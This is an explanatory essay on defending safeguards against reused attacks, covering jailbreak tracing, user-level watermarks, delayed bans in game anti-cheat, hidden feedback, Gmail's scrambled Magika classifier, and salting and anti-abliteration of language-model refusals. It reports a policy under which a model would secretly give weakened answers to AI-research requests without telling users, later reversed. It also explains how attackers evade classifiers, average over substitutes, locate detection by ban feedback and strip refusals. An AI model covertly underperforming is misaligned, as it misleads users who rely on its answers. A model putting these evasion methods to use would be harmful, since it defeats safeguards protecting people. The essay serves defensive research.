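Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, used another method, in which each copy of the classifier ignores its own random selection of pixels. Changing those pixels doesn't help the attacker, so an attack built on that copy tends to leave them unchanged. In a student project, *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024) extended the method to attackers who collude. With ten copies, they identified a single attacker 91 to 97% of the time. When two attackers combined their images, they identified both in an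 average of 56 to 85% of cases, depending on the task and attack. But they had to know the number of attackers and have the original image, and one of the classifiers lost ten percentage points of accuracy.

### Could a developer trace a jailbreak?

Nobody appears to have published a test of tracing jailbreaks to the accounts attackers used to develop them. A developer could simply assign each account a safeguard variant, wait for a jailbreak to appear on a forum, and run it many times against every variant. If it works 90% of the time on one variant and 60% on the others, its author probably developed it on an account with that variant.

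Tracing an exploit to one variant would narrow the search but rarely identify an account. If a million accounts share eight variants equally, a correct trace still leaves 125,000 suspects. A developer could reassign the variants at random every month, as AACS changes its combinations from film to film. If the same attacker publishes a jailbreak each month, every correct trace divides the number of suspects by eight, and seven traces are usually enough. But if each trace is right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time. A scoring system like Tardos's could tolerate some errors but would need more traces.

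Developers could also vary parts of the safeguard separately, so that each part carries one binary digit of a mark. A million accounts need at least 20 digits, and resisting five colluders takes about 1,000 even with the best possible code, but a safeguard has only a few components to vary. Such codes also rely on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can't alter digits on which their copies agree. This assumption fails for jailbreaks, since an attacker can reword any part of a prompt, including parts that work equally well on all the attacker's accounts.

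The strength of the traces is also unknown. Variants that differ only in their safety training would take few resources to make, but Chang and colleagues found that such models share almost all their jailbreaks. A jailbreak would therefore probably reveal little about which variant its author had used.

A semantic jailbreak leaves no trace because it works on every variant. Amazon's request to repair code, for example, would probably have looked the same whichever account the researchers had used. The investigator must therefore be able to conclude that no account stands out. Tardos's threshold allows this, but the rule Fang and colleagues used always selects an account, even if the attack came from a system outside the group.

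Differences in the variants' general strength can also mislead investigators. Helm and colleagues found large differences even between system prompts for the same model. Most jailbreaks would work best on the weakest variant, whoever developed them, so its users would repeatedly come under suspicion. Investigators would have to compare each result with how often that variant usually fails.

Attackers can also avoid being traced. If they test a jailbreak on several accounts and keep only what works on all of them, the result will carry less information about any single variant. They can also develop the jailbreak on an open-weight model without using an account. If they use a stolen account, even a perfect trace leads to its owner, so someone could frame a person by stealing their account.

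Even correctly tracing a jailbreak to its author doesn't show who published it. Developers pay outside testers to find jailbreaks, and someone else may leak a tester's report. A developer can keep a list of its own testers, but an unregistered independent researcher would look exactly like an attacker.

The large number of accounts makes wrong accusations likely. Suppose a test always flags the guilty account and also flags one innocent account in 10,000. Among a million accounts, it would flag about 100 innocent ones along with the guilty one. A flag could help a developer decide which records to examine, but it would be weak grounds for closing an account.

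Developers who keep records of conversations can search them for the published jailbreak or earlier drafts of it, which is often simpler than using marks and may identify the account directly. Marks would help mainly when the developer has deleted the records or promised a customer not to keep any.

### Marking the model's answers

A developer can mark the model's answers, though not an attacker's prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a common form of watermarking, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which possible next tokens count as "green", and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than usual. Anyone with the key can recognize the text by counting its green tokens.

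Cohen and colleagues designed a watermark that identifies individual users. As in the pay-television scheme with two keys per digit, the digits of a user's number determine which keys mark the text. To resist collusion, their watermark uses a fingerprinting code in place of an ordinary user number. They proved that if several users combine and edit their texts, the watermark can still identify at least one of them without accusing innocent users, except with negligible probability. The required text length grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders. The watermark could help trace a long harmful answer posted online, but not a short one or a jailbreak posted without the answer.

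*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such marks survive distillation, in which a competitor trains a "student" model on another model's answers. Its method uses green tokens that a student is especially likely to learn, and the owner then checks how often the student prefers them. If their expected share is γ and their observed share over n tests is g, the probability of seeing a share at least that high by chance is at most exp(−2n(g − γ)²). With an expected share of 50% and an observed share of 55% in 1,000 tests, this upper limit is 0.7%.

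On a set of mathematics problems, this probability was 1% with their method and 9% with an ordinary watermark that left the original model equally accurate. *TextSeal* (2026) also found that watermarks transfer reliably to student models. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the mark transferred even to students that received only scores for their own answers and never the teacher's answers. It remained detectable after further training, although targeted removal weakened it. Xu and colleagues use one secret key for the whole model, so their test can show that somebody copied the model but not which accounts collected the answers.

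Anthropic's watermark for Claude doesn't identify accounts. Android Authority quotes the company as saying that its key can only show how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. Detection works poorly on short samples, and the watermark is weaker in factual passages, where the model has fewer words to choose from. Technical instructions may therefore be among the harder texts to trace.

Marks for individual users would also face opposition. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, report that many users see detailed tracking as a violation of their privacy, and that some paraphrase their text to remove the mark. Their watermark measures only the share of AI-written text in a large collection. In one test, its estimates were typically off by about four percentage points, which is accurate enough to follow trends in AI use. But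 the watermark deliberately limits how much any single text can reveal, so it gives an investigator almost no evidence about who produced a particular text.

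## Do delayed bans and withheld feedback slow attackers down?

When a defender closes an account for using an exploit, the exploit's author learns that the defender can detect it. Makers of online games have dealt with this problem for more than twenty years. Players of shooting games can buy cheats, which are programs that aim for them or show opponents through walls. Game companies use anti-cheat software, much of which runs on players' computers, to look for cheats, and they ban the accounts they catch. Some deliberately wait several days before banning an account.

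### What an instant ban teaches

Suppose a cheat has 16 parts and the anti-cheat software recognizes one of them. If bans are instant, the cheat's developer can run half of the parts on a test account. If the account is banned, the recognized part is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other. Each test halves the number of parts left to check, so four tests find the recognized one. The developer can then rewrite it and be selling the cheat again the next day.

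If each ban comes seven days late, each test takes a week, and four tests in a row take 28 days. Many companies also wait and ban detected accounts together in a ban wave. By then the developer may have released several versions of the cheat, so they can't tell from the date of a ban which change led to detection.

But a developer with four accounts can run all four tests at the same time. If the parts are numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, each account runs the parts that have a 1 in a different position. After a single week, the pattern of bans gives the number of the recognized part. The delay therefore works best when accounts are expensive. Krafton, the publisher of *PUBG*, bans 60,000 to 100,000 accounts a week, and sellers' prices have risen because accounts are harder to produce, according to PC Gamer's *PUBG dev says it bans up to 100,000 accounts a week*.

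### What game companies do

Valve, which runs the game store Steam, has delayed bans since it released the second version of Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) in 2005. According to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, VAC marks an account as soon as it finds a cheat, but the player notices nothing for a variable period, usually at least a few days. In *Goals and methodology*, a guide for game developers, Valve says it wants to make it hard for cheaters to know whether VAC is detecting a cheat. Valve also refuses to tell banned players which program VAC found, according to Steam Support's *I've been VAC banned*.

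Tom's Hardware's *Valve Bans Nearly 100,000 Cheaters Over Two Days* reports that the tracking site SteamDB counted 28,469 VAC bans on July 18 of one year and 61,479 the next day, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 in the days before. Besides delaying bans, Valve introduced VAC Live in 2023, which can ban players during a match, according to CSDelta, a website about *Counter-Strike 2*.

Activision banned at least 265,000 accounts from *Call of Duty: Warzone* between March 2020 and a wave of at least 50,000 bans reported by Vice. According to a statement quoted in the article, one reason to ban in waves is commercial. Sellers claim their cheats are undetectable and blame any customer who gets banned, but that excuse is less believable when thousands of customers lose their accounts on the same day.

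Blizzard says little about how it catches cheaters in *Overwatch*, except that it combines players' behavior, reports from other players, machine learning and its own anti-cheat software. Bungie, the maker of *Destiny 2*, has sued cheat sellers and won $6.7 million from one. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) found in *Anti-Cheat* that all the sites Bungie sued were still selling cheats, though only one offered a cheat for *Destiny 2*. Riot Games protects *Valorant* with Vanguard, which starts when the computer boots and keeps running even when nobody is playing.

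### Cheat prices and downtime

Collins and colleagues ran 14 experiments on the anti-cheat software of eleven shooting games and ranked the games by how strong their protection was. They also collected cheat prices from 21 websites. Cheats cost $10 to $240 a month, and prices were higher for better-protected games, with a correlation of 0.95. A game's popularity made hardly any difference to the price.

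They also spent 37 days monitoring nine sites that show customers which cheats are working. On average, cheats for *Valorant* worked 50% of the time, compared with 70% for *Fortnite*, 86% for *Counter-Strike 2* and 98% for *Battlefield 1*. Sellers may exaggerate these figures, but they have the same reason to do so for every game. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) also concludes that strong defenses make cheating more expensive and less reliable without ending it.

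The study did not isolate the effect of delaying bans. The two best-protected games, *Valorant* and *Fortnite*, mostly blocked the test cheats immediately rather than hiding what they had detected. *Counter-Strike 2* uses VAC, which delays bans but detected few of the test cheats, so delay evidently can't make up for weak detection.

Changing the game also disrupts cheats. Half the cheats that Collins and colleagues were monitoring failed within a day of one update to *The Finals*. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) describes a system that applies automated software diversity to games, giving each player a differently built copy and replacing it at fairly regular intervals. Cheat developers can still write a cheat that finds the data it needs in any build, but this is harder.

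### What the delay costs honest players

Cheaters keep spoiling matches while a company waits to ban them. Suppose the company needs 30 days to detect each new version of a cheat, and the cheat's developer needs one day to rewrite the part that gave it away, after finding that part. With instant bans, finding it takes another day. The table compares instant bans with a seven-day delay, assuming that nobody can use the cheat between the ban and the repair.

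| Bans and tests | Days the cheat works | Days it is down | Share of time it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant bans | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Seven-day delay, four tests in a row | 37 | 29 | 56% |
| Seven-day delay, four tests at once | 37 | 8 | 82% |
| Seven-day delay, but the developer finds the part without tests in a day | 37 | 2 | 95% |

If 1,000 cheaters each play five matches a day with nine other people, they spoil a match for someone 45,000 times a day. A seven-day delay adds 315,000 spoiled matches by the same count, but if the cheat's developer runs the tests one after another, the number of days with cheating falls from 342 to 205 a year. In general, a delay of d days helps only if it multiplies the cheat's downtime by more than 1 + d/S, where S is the number of days the company needs to detect a new version. With a seven-day delay and S = 30, downtime must increase by more than 23%.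 If the company can detect new versions in three days, downtime must more than triple, so the company has more reason to ban at once.

The last row of the table is realistic because cheat developers can study anti-cheat software that runs on their own computers. In 2014 Valve's head, Gabe Newell, described a VAC check that led to 570 bans but worked for only 13 days before cheat developers got around it, according to Techdirt's *Valve*.

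The number of cheaters may also grow during the delay, because a cheat that seems safe attracts buyers. If the number grew by two-thirds, the benefit in the second row would disappear. eTeknix's *Valve Report Issuing 95,000 Bans In Just 7 Days* blames delayed bans for flooding the PC version of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* with cheaters. A company can reduce the harm by matching suspected cheaters only with one another until it bans them. Collins and colleagues report that, according to cheat forums, *Warzone* puts suspects into separate "low trust" matches.

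### Blocked requests to a language model

Attackers also learn from the requests a language model blocks. Suppose a jailbreak depends on ten choices with two options each, which gives 1,024 combinations. If the responses show whether each change helped, the attacker can settle the choices one by one in about ten tries. If they show nothing until all ten are right, the attacker needs about 512 tries on average. Real safeguards give an amount of feedback somewhere between these two extremes.

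A developer can hide the reason for a failure but has more trouble hiding success, because the attacker is trying to get the answer itself. The possible responses differ in what they reveal:

| Response | What the attacker learns at once | What an honest user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | a safeguard reacted, and perhaps why | no answer, but a chance to rephrase or complain |
| Silent block, such as an empty reply | the request failed, but not why | no answer, and no way to tell a safeguard from a fault |
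| Announced fallback to a weaker model | a safeguard reacted | a weaker answer, labeled as such |
| Unannounced fallback | nothing certain | a weaker answer that seems to be the model's best |
| Account action after later review | nothing until the review | an uninterrupted answer, but possibly a mistaken ban later |

An attacker can often detect an unannounced fallback to a weaker model by using tasks with known answers. Suppose the strong model solves 80% of these tasks and the weaker one 40%. If the attacker tries ten tasks and assumes that seven or more correct answers came from the strong model, they will identify the strong model correctly 88% of the time and the weaker one 95% of the time. The fallback therefore makes each test take about ten times as many queries, but it doesn't stop the search. It works better when the attacker can't check the answers, as with an untested laboratory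 procedure.

No published experiment seems to have compared how the same attackers perform when they are told about blocks and when they are not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a public contest in which participants made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Anthropic cautions that participants could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Its own automated attacker could, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. This suggests that strong safeguards can withstand some searching even when attackers see every block, but the contest and the automated test differed in too many ways to show how much the feedback helped.

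Delayed bans suit game cheating because the harm builds up gradually. If a cheater would otherwise have played for a year, a ban after seven days still prevents 98% of the harm. But if someone gets complete instructions for a weapon in one answer, they still have them when the account is closed a week later. Fraud and network intrusion fall in between, since both need many new answers over time. A developer with both classifiers and account monitoring, such as Anthropic, can block the most dangerous requests immediately and delay account bans, so that attackers don't learn which behavior the monitoring detected.

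### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards that included hidden limits on helping to build advanced language models. The limits covered work such as designing AI chips or systems for large training runs. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up competitors whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards.

The software developer Simon Willison quoted the original wording on his blog the next day (Willison (2026)). Under that wording, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective without telling users, for example by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or using a lightly retrained version. Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model, so Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, is wrong to describe the limits as a silent switch to a weaker model.

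Researchers objected within hours, according to Fortune (2026). *Behold Mythos!* reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball criticized Anthropic for making the model worse at AI research without telling the user. Anthropic gave way on June 10, announcing that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and that users would see when this happened. It apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

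The *System Card*'s changelog entry for June 11 confirms that Anthropic updated the safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges in a later section that the first version altered the model's capabilities while it was running. Users of the Claude apps now see which model answered. By default, developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a block and the category of the reason for it, but they can choose an automatic fallback instead.

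### Secrecy or notice?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes in full Anthropic's practical argument for secrecy. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly, release it sooner and block very few harmless requests by mistake. By contrast, Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's visible cyber classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. The security company NCC Group likewise considers secrecy about detection methods a basic tool against game cheats.

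Telling users when the safeguard has affected their answers matters most for those it affects by mistake. A researcher whose training code performs badly needs to know whether the idea was wrong or the safeguard made the model's answers worse. If the safeguard can do this secretly, even users it never flagged have reason to distrust a poor answer. The law firm Fenwick similarly says that game players are more likely to consider a ban unfair if they can't see how the company makes its decisions.

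Visible action also makes mistakes easier to correct. In January 2026 many *Counter-Strike 2* players complained that VAC had banned them unfairly, and Valve reversed a small number of mistaken bans, according to PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026). A researcher can't appeal if they never learn that a safeguard has weakened an answer.

The argument for secrecy was weak in Fable 5's case. Anthropic had already disclosed that the limits existed, so competing developers, who measure their training results closely, could have looked for signs of weakened help. Much of the harm from secrecy would have fallen on honest researchers.

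A developer can also tell users that a safeguard has acted without revealing what triggered it. Valve, for example, tells players that they have been banned but not which program caused the ban. Anthropic reveals a little more by telling software developers which kind of safeguard blocked a request. This helps honest users decide what to change, but attackers also learn which classifier to work on.

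## Does a secret, retrained classifier resist attacks built on a public one?

Withholding feedback is of little use if attackers can download the classifier and test it in private. Google faced this problem with Magika, a small neural network that recognizes file types, because it published Magika as open source and also used it in Gmail to help decide which malware scanner should check an attachment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked this system with Gmail's permission and then looked for a private version that attackers could not prepare for.

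### The public model in Gmail

Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware. Running every specialized scanner on every file would be slow and expensive, so Magika and some simpler tools identify each file's type and send the file to a matching scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The public and production versions had the same weights, so anyone could calculate the production model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient to choose which bytes to change. They tested 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types Magika could identify, and changing five bytes made Magika misclassify the file 90% of the time.

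Some of those changes would have damaged the file. In a second test on seven common formats, the researchers changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments, and needed 13 bytes for 90% success. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their own accounts. To do this they had to fool Magika, but they also had to remove the file extension, get past the simpler file-type tools and pick malware that popular antivirus programs missed.

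### Making the private model different

Google could leave Magika public and run a different, secret version in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers would know how Google trained this version, apart from its random choices and secrets, and could train their own models, called substitutes, on similar data. The attacker alters a file until it fools a substitute, then hopes it also fools the real classifier.

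Retraining the same network with a new random seed produces different weights. Files with ten bytes changed to fool one substitute model also fooled the retrained model 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the exact model. However, attackers can train several substitutes and search for changes that fool all of them. Such changes are less likely to depend on a quirk of any one model. As the number of substitutes grew, the success rate approached that of an attack on the exact model.

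The researchers next changed the network's architecture by varying the number and size of its layers. Attacks built on a single substitute became considerably harder to transfer, but attackers recovered some of their success by training substitutes with a mix of architectures.

**Hidden preprocessing.** Google could also keep secret which bytes the model reads, for example by shifting each of the three segments by up to a few hundred bytes. Against this defense, attackers trained up to 4,096 substitute models that read from randomly chosen positions, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. They could reduce the computation needed by first sending test files to the real classifier and using its outputs to narrow down the positions.

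In **adversarial training**, the defender adds altered files to the training data with their correct labels. Training against ten changed bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, tripling the number of errors, and training against 15 reduced it to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded almost every time.

**Separated gradients.** The last of these methods retrains the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. The training minimizes

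L = L_xe + λ·C_s,

where L_xe penalizes wrong file types, C_s measures how similar the two models' gradients are, and λ sets how much that similarity counts. Accuracy hardly changed, and attacks built on the public model alone transferred less often. But attackers who knew the method could use it to train more substitutes, and their success rate rose again.

### Averaging over randomness

Around 2017, several teams proposed defending image classifiers by adding a random step to every classification. A defense by Xie and colleagues resized a square image from 299 pixels wide to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide, allowing 12,528 combinations, or almost 14 bits of entropy. Under the strongest attack the team tested, the classifier still recognized 32.8% of the images.

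Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced this to 0%. Their method, expectation over transformation, does not try to guess the random choice. It searches for a change to the image that works on average. At each step the attacker draws k random versions of the defense, t_1 to t_k, and follows the average gradient

(1/k) Σ ∇L(f(t_i(x))),

where x is the image, f is the classifier and L measures its error. The differences between the versions largely cancel out, and what remains is a direction that fools most of them. Ten versions per step were enough to defeat another defense, which randomly switched off parts of the network. Images made this way fooled the resizing defense ten times out of ten, so drawing a new random choice for every request gave no protection.

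Bits of entropy are a poor measure of this kind of defense because one altered image can work under thousands of random choices, whereas an exploit that contains the wrong memory address usually fails. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, and they defeated six of those completely and one partly.

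Attackers with many substitutes do much the same thing, except that they average over models the defender might have trained. How much this helps depends on how similar the models' gradients are. Suppose all gradients have the same length, and any two models' gradients have a cosine similarity of ρ, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average gradient of n substitutes then has a similarity to the secret model's gradient of

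ρ√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.1, this rises from 0.10 with one substitute to 0.23 with ten and 0.31 with 512. If ρ is 0.001, even 512 substitutes reach only 0.02. Training more substitutes strengthens what the models share, so it achieves little if they share almost nothing.

### What makes attacks transfer

Making a model's internal workings different isn't enough to stop attacks from transferring to it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that give the same answer to every input but represent it differently inside, so any change to the input that fools one must also fool the other. But if an attacker could alter the first network's internal numbers directly, the same alteration would usually do little to the second. With H internal numbers and a random rotation between the two representations, the average effect on the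 second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, or 1.2% for H = 4,096.

A defender can make attacks fail to transfer if the private classifier disagrees with the public one on altered files, though the two must still agree on ordinary files. Changing only the random seed may not create enough disagreement. When Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, altered images worked about as well, or only slightly worse, on classifiers the attack had not used. In small artificial models, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the models came to arrange their internal features in the same way.

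Attacks can also transfer better between models with shared origins. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) compared 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces. Sharing a network design raised the success of one type of attack by 22 percentage points, and sharing the same kind of pretraining raised the success of another type by 21 points. A classifier fine-tuned from a public model may therefore inherit weaknesses that attackers can study in the original.

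The average success rate from one substitute was only 7% for the first type of attack and 20% for the second. But when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any version of it worked, the rate was 64%, even after they excluded substitutes that shared the target's network design or had its complete training data. This is an upper limit, because a real attacker would have to try the versions to find one that works. Still, a low average gives little protection against someone who can make many attempts.

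Training models to resist attacks can make them more alike. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that attacks built on adversarially trained image classifiers reduced the accuracy of other such classifiers to 13%, compared with 33% for attacks between ordinary classifiers. Adversarially trained models seem to rely on the same meaningful features, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary models rely more on textures.

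The size of this effect depends on how much the attacker may change each image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, allowed changes a quarter as large as Awad and colleagues did, and attacks between adversarially trained classifiers succeeded only about 6% of the time. Attacks transferred far better between purifiers, which clean up an image before it reaches a classifier. An attack built on one succeeded against others 80% of the time on average, so switching among them at random would add little protection. However, all the purifiers fed the same classifier, so the attacker already had an exact copy of part of each target.

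In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tried to remove the common direction that averaging attacks rely on. They placed four small filters in front of an image classifier and trained them so that their gradients pointed in different directions. Against attackers who averaged over the filters, the classifiers kept 48 to 57% accuracy, while an older defense that randomly changed images kept 0 to 11%. Without the part of the training that separated the gradients, accuracy was only 3 to 10%. Guesmi and Shafique ran all these attacks themselves, and the defenses broken in 2018 had also done well in their developers' tests.

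### Scrambling files with a secret key

For Gmail, Nasr and colleagues used hidden preprocessing to try to separate gradients. They scrambled the input with a secret key and trained the classifier on the result. Researchers had already tried this on images. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) shuffles the pixels within each small block of an image. A block of n pixels allows n! keys, or about 21 trillion (44 bits) for 16 pixels. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) also depends on the key staying secret. According to *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024), giving models different keys can reduce transfer between them, even if they share an architecture.

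The Gmail defense uses part of AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. AES applies several rounds of scrambling. A standard round replaces each byte with another, moves bytes to new positions, mixes them in groups of four and combines the block with the key. The defense works as follows:

1. Divide the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
2. Apply one round of AES to each block, always with the same secret key.
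3. Train the classifier on files scrambled this way.
4. Scramble every attachment with the same key before classifying it.

The classifier can still learn file types because identical blocks always produce identical results. PDF files, for instance, begin with nearly the same characters, and scrambling turns these into another pattern that the classifier can learn. When the researchers used a mode of AES in which each block also depends on the blocks before it, accuracy fell sharply.

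More rounds also ruin accuracy. In standard AES, changing one byte affects four bytes of the block after one round and all 16 after two, so two PDF headers that differ only in the version number would look unrelated after two rounds, and the classifier could no longer use their similarity. A single round preserves some of that similarity while still making the same altered byte produce different patterns under different keys. A change that fools a substitute is therefore much less likely to fool the private model.

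To test the defense, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitutes with different keys and seeds and searched for changes that fooled all of them. The attack succeeded only 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes. Some of these successes may have been ordinary mistakes, since changing many bytes at random can also mislead the classifier. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Nasr and colleagues worked with Google's engineers to deploy it in Gmail.

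This attack used an eighth as many substitutes as the largest attack on hidden preprocessing, so the two tests are not fully comparable. An attacker could not find a full AES key, which has at least 128 bits, by training a model for each guess. But averaging over substitutes can succeed without the right key if the models share enough weaknesses, and a test with thousands of substitutes would have measured this better.

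### Remaining ways around the key

A malware author can easily change fifty bytes. In most common binary formats, attackers can freely change more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is useful for comparing defenses but doesn't fully capture the attacker's effort. An attacker can also send more than one file. If each had an independent 20% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who sent five would get one through on average.

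The key protects only against attacks prepared elsewhere. Attackers can still send many files to the real system and learn from its responses, and the researchers report that a large enough search can get around the defense. They also found that attacking the target directly worked better than transferring an attack from substitutes. Google can make direct attacks harder by limiting or monitoring queries. Gmail's users share the private model, so a file that fools it for one recipient would probably fool it for any other.

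A leaked key would remove most of the added protection, much as a leaked address does under ASLR. Attackers could use the key to train substitute models, and the private model would be little safer than one retrained with a new seed. Someone who also had the weights could attack it the same way Nasr and colleagues attacked the original Magika. Google would have to retrain the classifier to change the key, whereas an operating system can choose a new memory layout each time a program starts.

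Nasr and colleagues think the defense works because file types differ so clearly that a classifier can still tell them apart after scrambling. They doubt it would work as well for harder tasks with subtler patterns, where accuracy could fall much further. Language is probably one of these tasks, because a safeguard has to tell a harmful request from a harmless one that differs by only a few words. Developers also usually build safeguards on a model trained on ordinary text, and scrambling the text would make most of that training useless.

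## Do randomized or individualized language models resist reused jailbreaks?

A developer can vary the language model, its instructions or the way it samples its output, instead of scrambling the input text. Some methods give each customer or account a fixed variant, and others draw a new one for every request.

### Salting a model's refusals

In October 2025 the security company Sophos proposed LLM salting, which changes how a copy of a model refuses. Vörös explained in *Locking it down* (2025) that many companies build chatbots on the same few barely modified models, so one jailbreak can work on all of them. The name comes from password security. Websites store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash. An attacker can build a table of hashes for millions of likely passwords once, then look up stolen hashes in it. If the site adds a random value, the salt, to each password before hashing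 it, the attacker needs a new table for every salt.

Earlier research by Arditi and colleagues found that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in the activations of its layers. To find it, Vörös averaged the activations for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

In the original model, activations point along r for harmful requests and away from it for harmless ones. Automated search can find character strings that shift a harmful request's activations away from r, so the model treats the request as harmless.

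Salting briefly retrains the model to minimize L = L_CE + L_salt. L_CE is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the answers coherent and trains the model to keep refusing what it refused before. L_salt grows with the cosine similarity between r and the activations for harmful requests. To reduce both, the model has to keep refusing while its activations align less with r. Vörös applied L_salt only to layers 16 to 20, where refusals followed r most closely.

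The test used two small open-weight models, LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, with 300 jailbreaks for each. Every jailbreak ended in a string found by automated search and worked on the original model. After salting, about eight of the 300 still worked on LLaMA (2.75%) and about four on Vicuna (1.35%). Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not measurably change.

The fall from 100% overstates the effect, because Vörös selected jailbreaks that worked on the original model, and almost any change to a model will make some of those fail. Ordinary fine-tuning or a different system prompt already reduced success on LLaMA to about 40 to 60%. The fall from roughly half to 2.75% is a fairer measure, and it is still large. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly moved the refusal direction. This fits the broader finding in *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) that fine-tuned models inherit jailbreaks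 from the public model they come from.

All of these attacks predated the defense. An attacker with access to a salted copy could rerun the search on it, and Vörös did not test how much harder this would be. The test also left out larger models and fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play. Leaving out fluent jailbreaks matters because newer models already resist search-made strings. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, tried nine attack methods on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. The kind of string Vörös used never worked in 50 attempts, while a method that produces readable prompts succeeded 76% of the time. MMLU also doesn't measure false refusals, so salting may cause some that the test missed.

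### Would two salted copies differ?

*Getting salty with LLMs* (Vörös and Gelman, 2025) states that salting forces attackers to recompute their attacks for each salted copy. This is true only if the copies differ from one another, but the experiment compared salted models only with the originals, not with each other.

There is some reason to doubt that salting prevents attackers from reusing jailbreaks. Unlike a password salt, L_salt has no random component, as Vörös describes it. It pushes every copy of a model away from the same direction r, and Vörös suspects that it effectively reverses that direction. If so, all salted copies may end up much alike. An attacker would then need one set of jailbreaks for unsalted models and another for salted ones, so salting would add a single bit of entropy.

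Chance differences in training, such as the order of the examples, may do little to make salted copies vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues found that repeating safety training with the examples in a different order hardly changed which jailbreaks worked. Angell and colleagues found no weak transfer between highly similar models, and they saw a tighter link between similarity and transfer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Large salted copies might therefore share even more jailbreaks than smaller ones.

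A defender could give each copy of a model its own randomly chosen refusal direction. There would be many nearly orthogonal directions to choose from. Each layer of LLaMA-2-7B, for example, has 4,096 activations per token, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. It is unknown whether this would stop jailbreaks from transferring, since they may exploit something the copies still have in common. Researchers could test this by building jailbreaks on one copy and trying them on another.

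### Random refusal signals in open weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can estimate its refusal direction and edit it out of the weights, a process called abliteration that permanently removes most refusals. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) presents AMRA, a method meant to make this direction harder to find. AMRA edits the weights so that activations that normally signal refusal become random "aliases". It then corrects the later layers so that an alias still leads to a refusal.

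Truong attacked two models with and without this protection and scored how strongly they still refused. With it, the score rose from 5.7 to 7.8 on Llama-3-8B and from −16.0 to −1.3 on Gemma-2-9B, where the attack still partly succeeded. Llama lost less than half a percentage point on MMLU. Gemma's performance fell more, with its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems dropping from 56% to 34%.

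AMRA is meant to stop people who edit weights, not people who copy prompts. The developer applies it once before release, so everyone who downloads the model gets the same aliases. It is useless if the unprotected weights are already public, because attackers can edit those instead.

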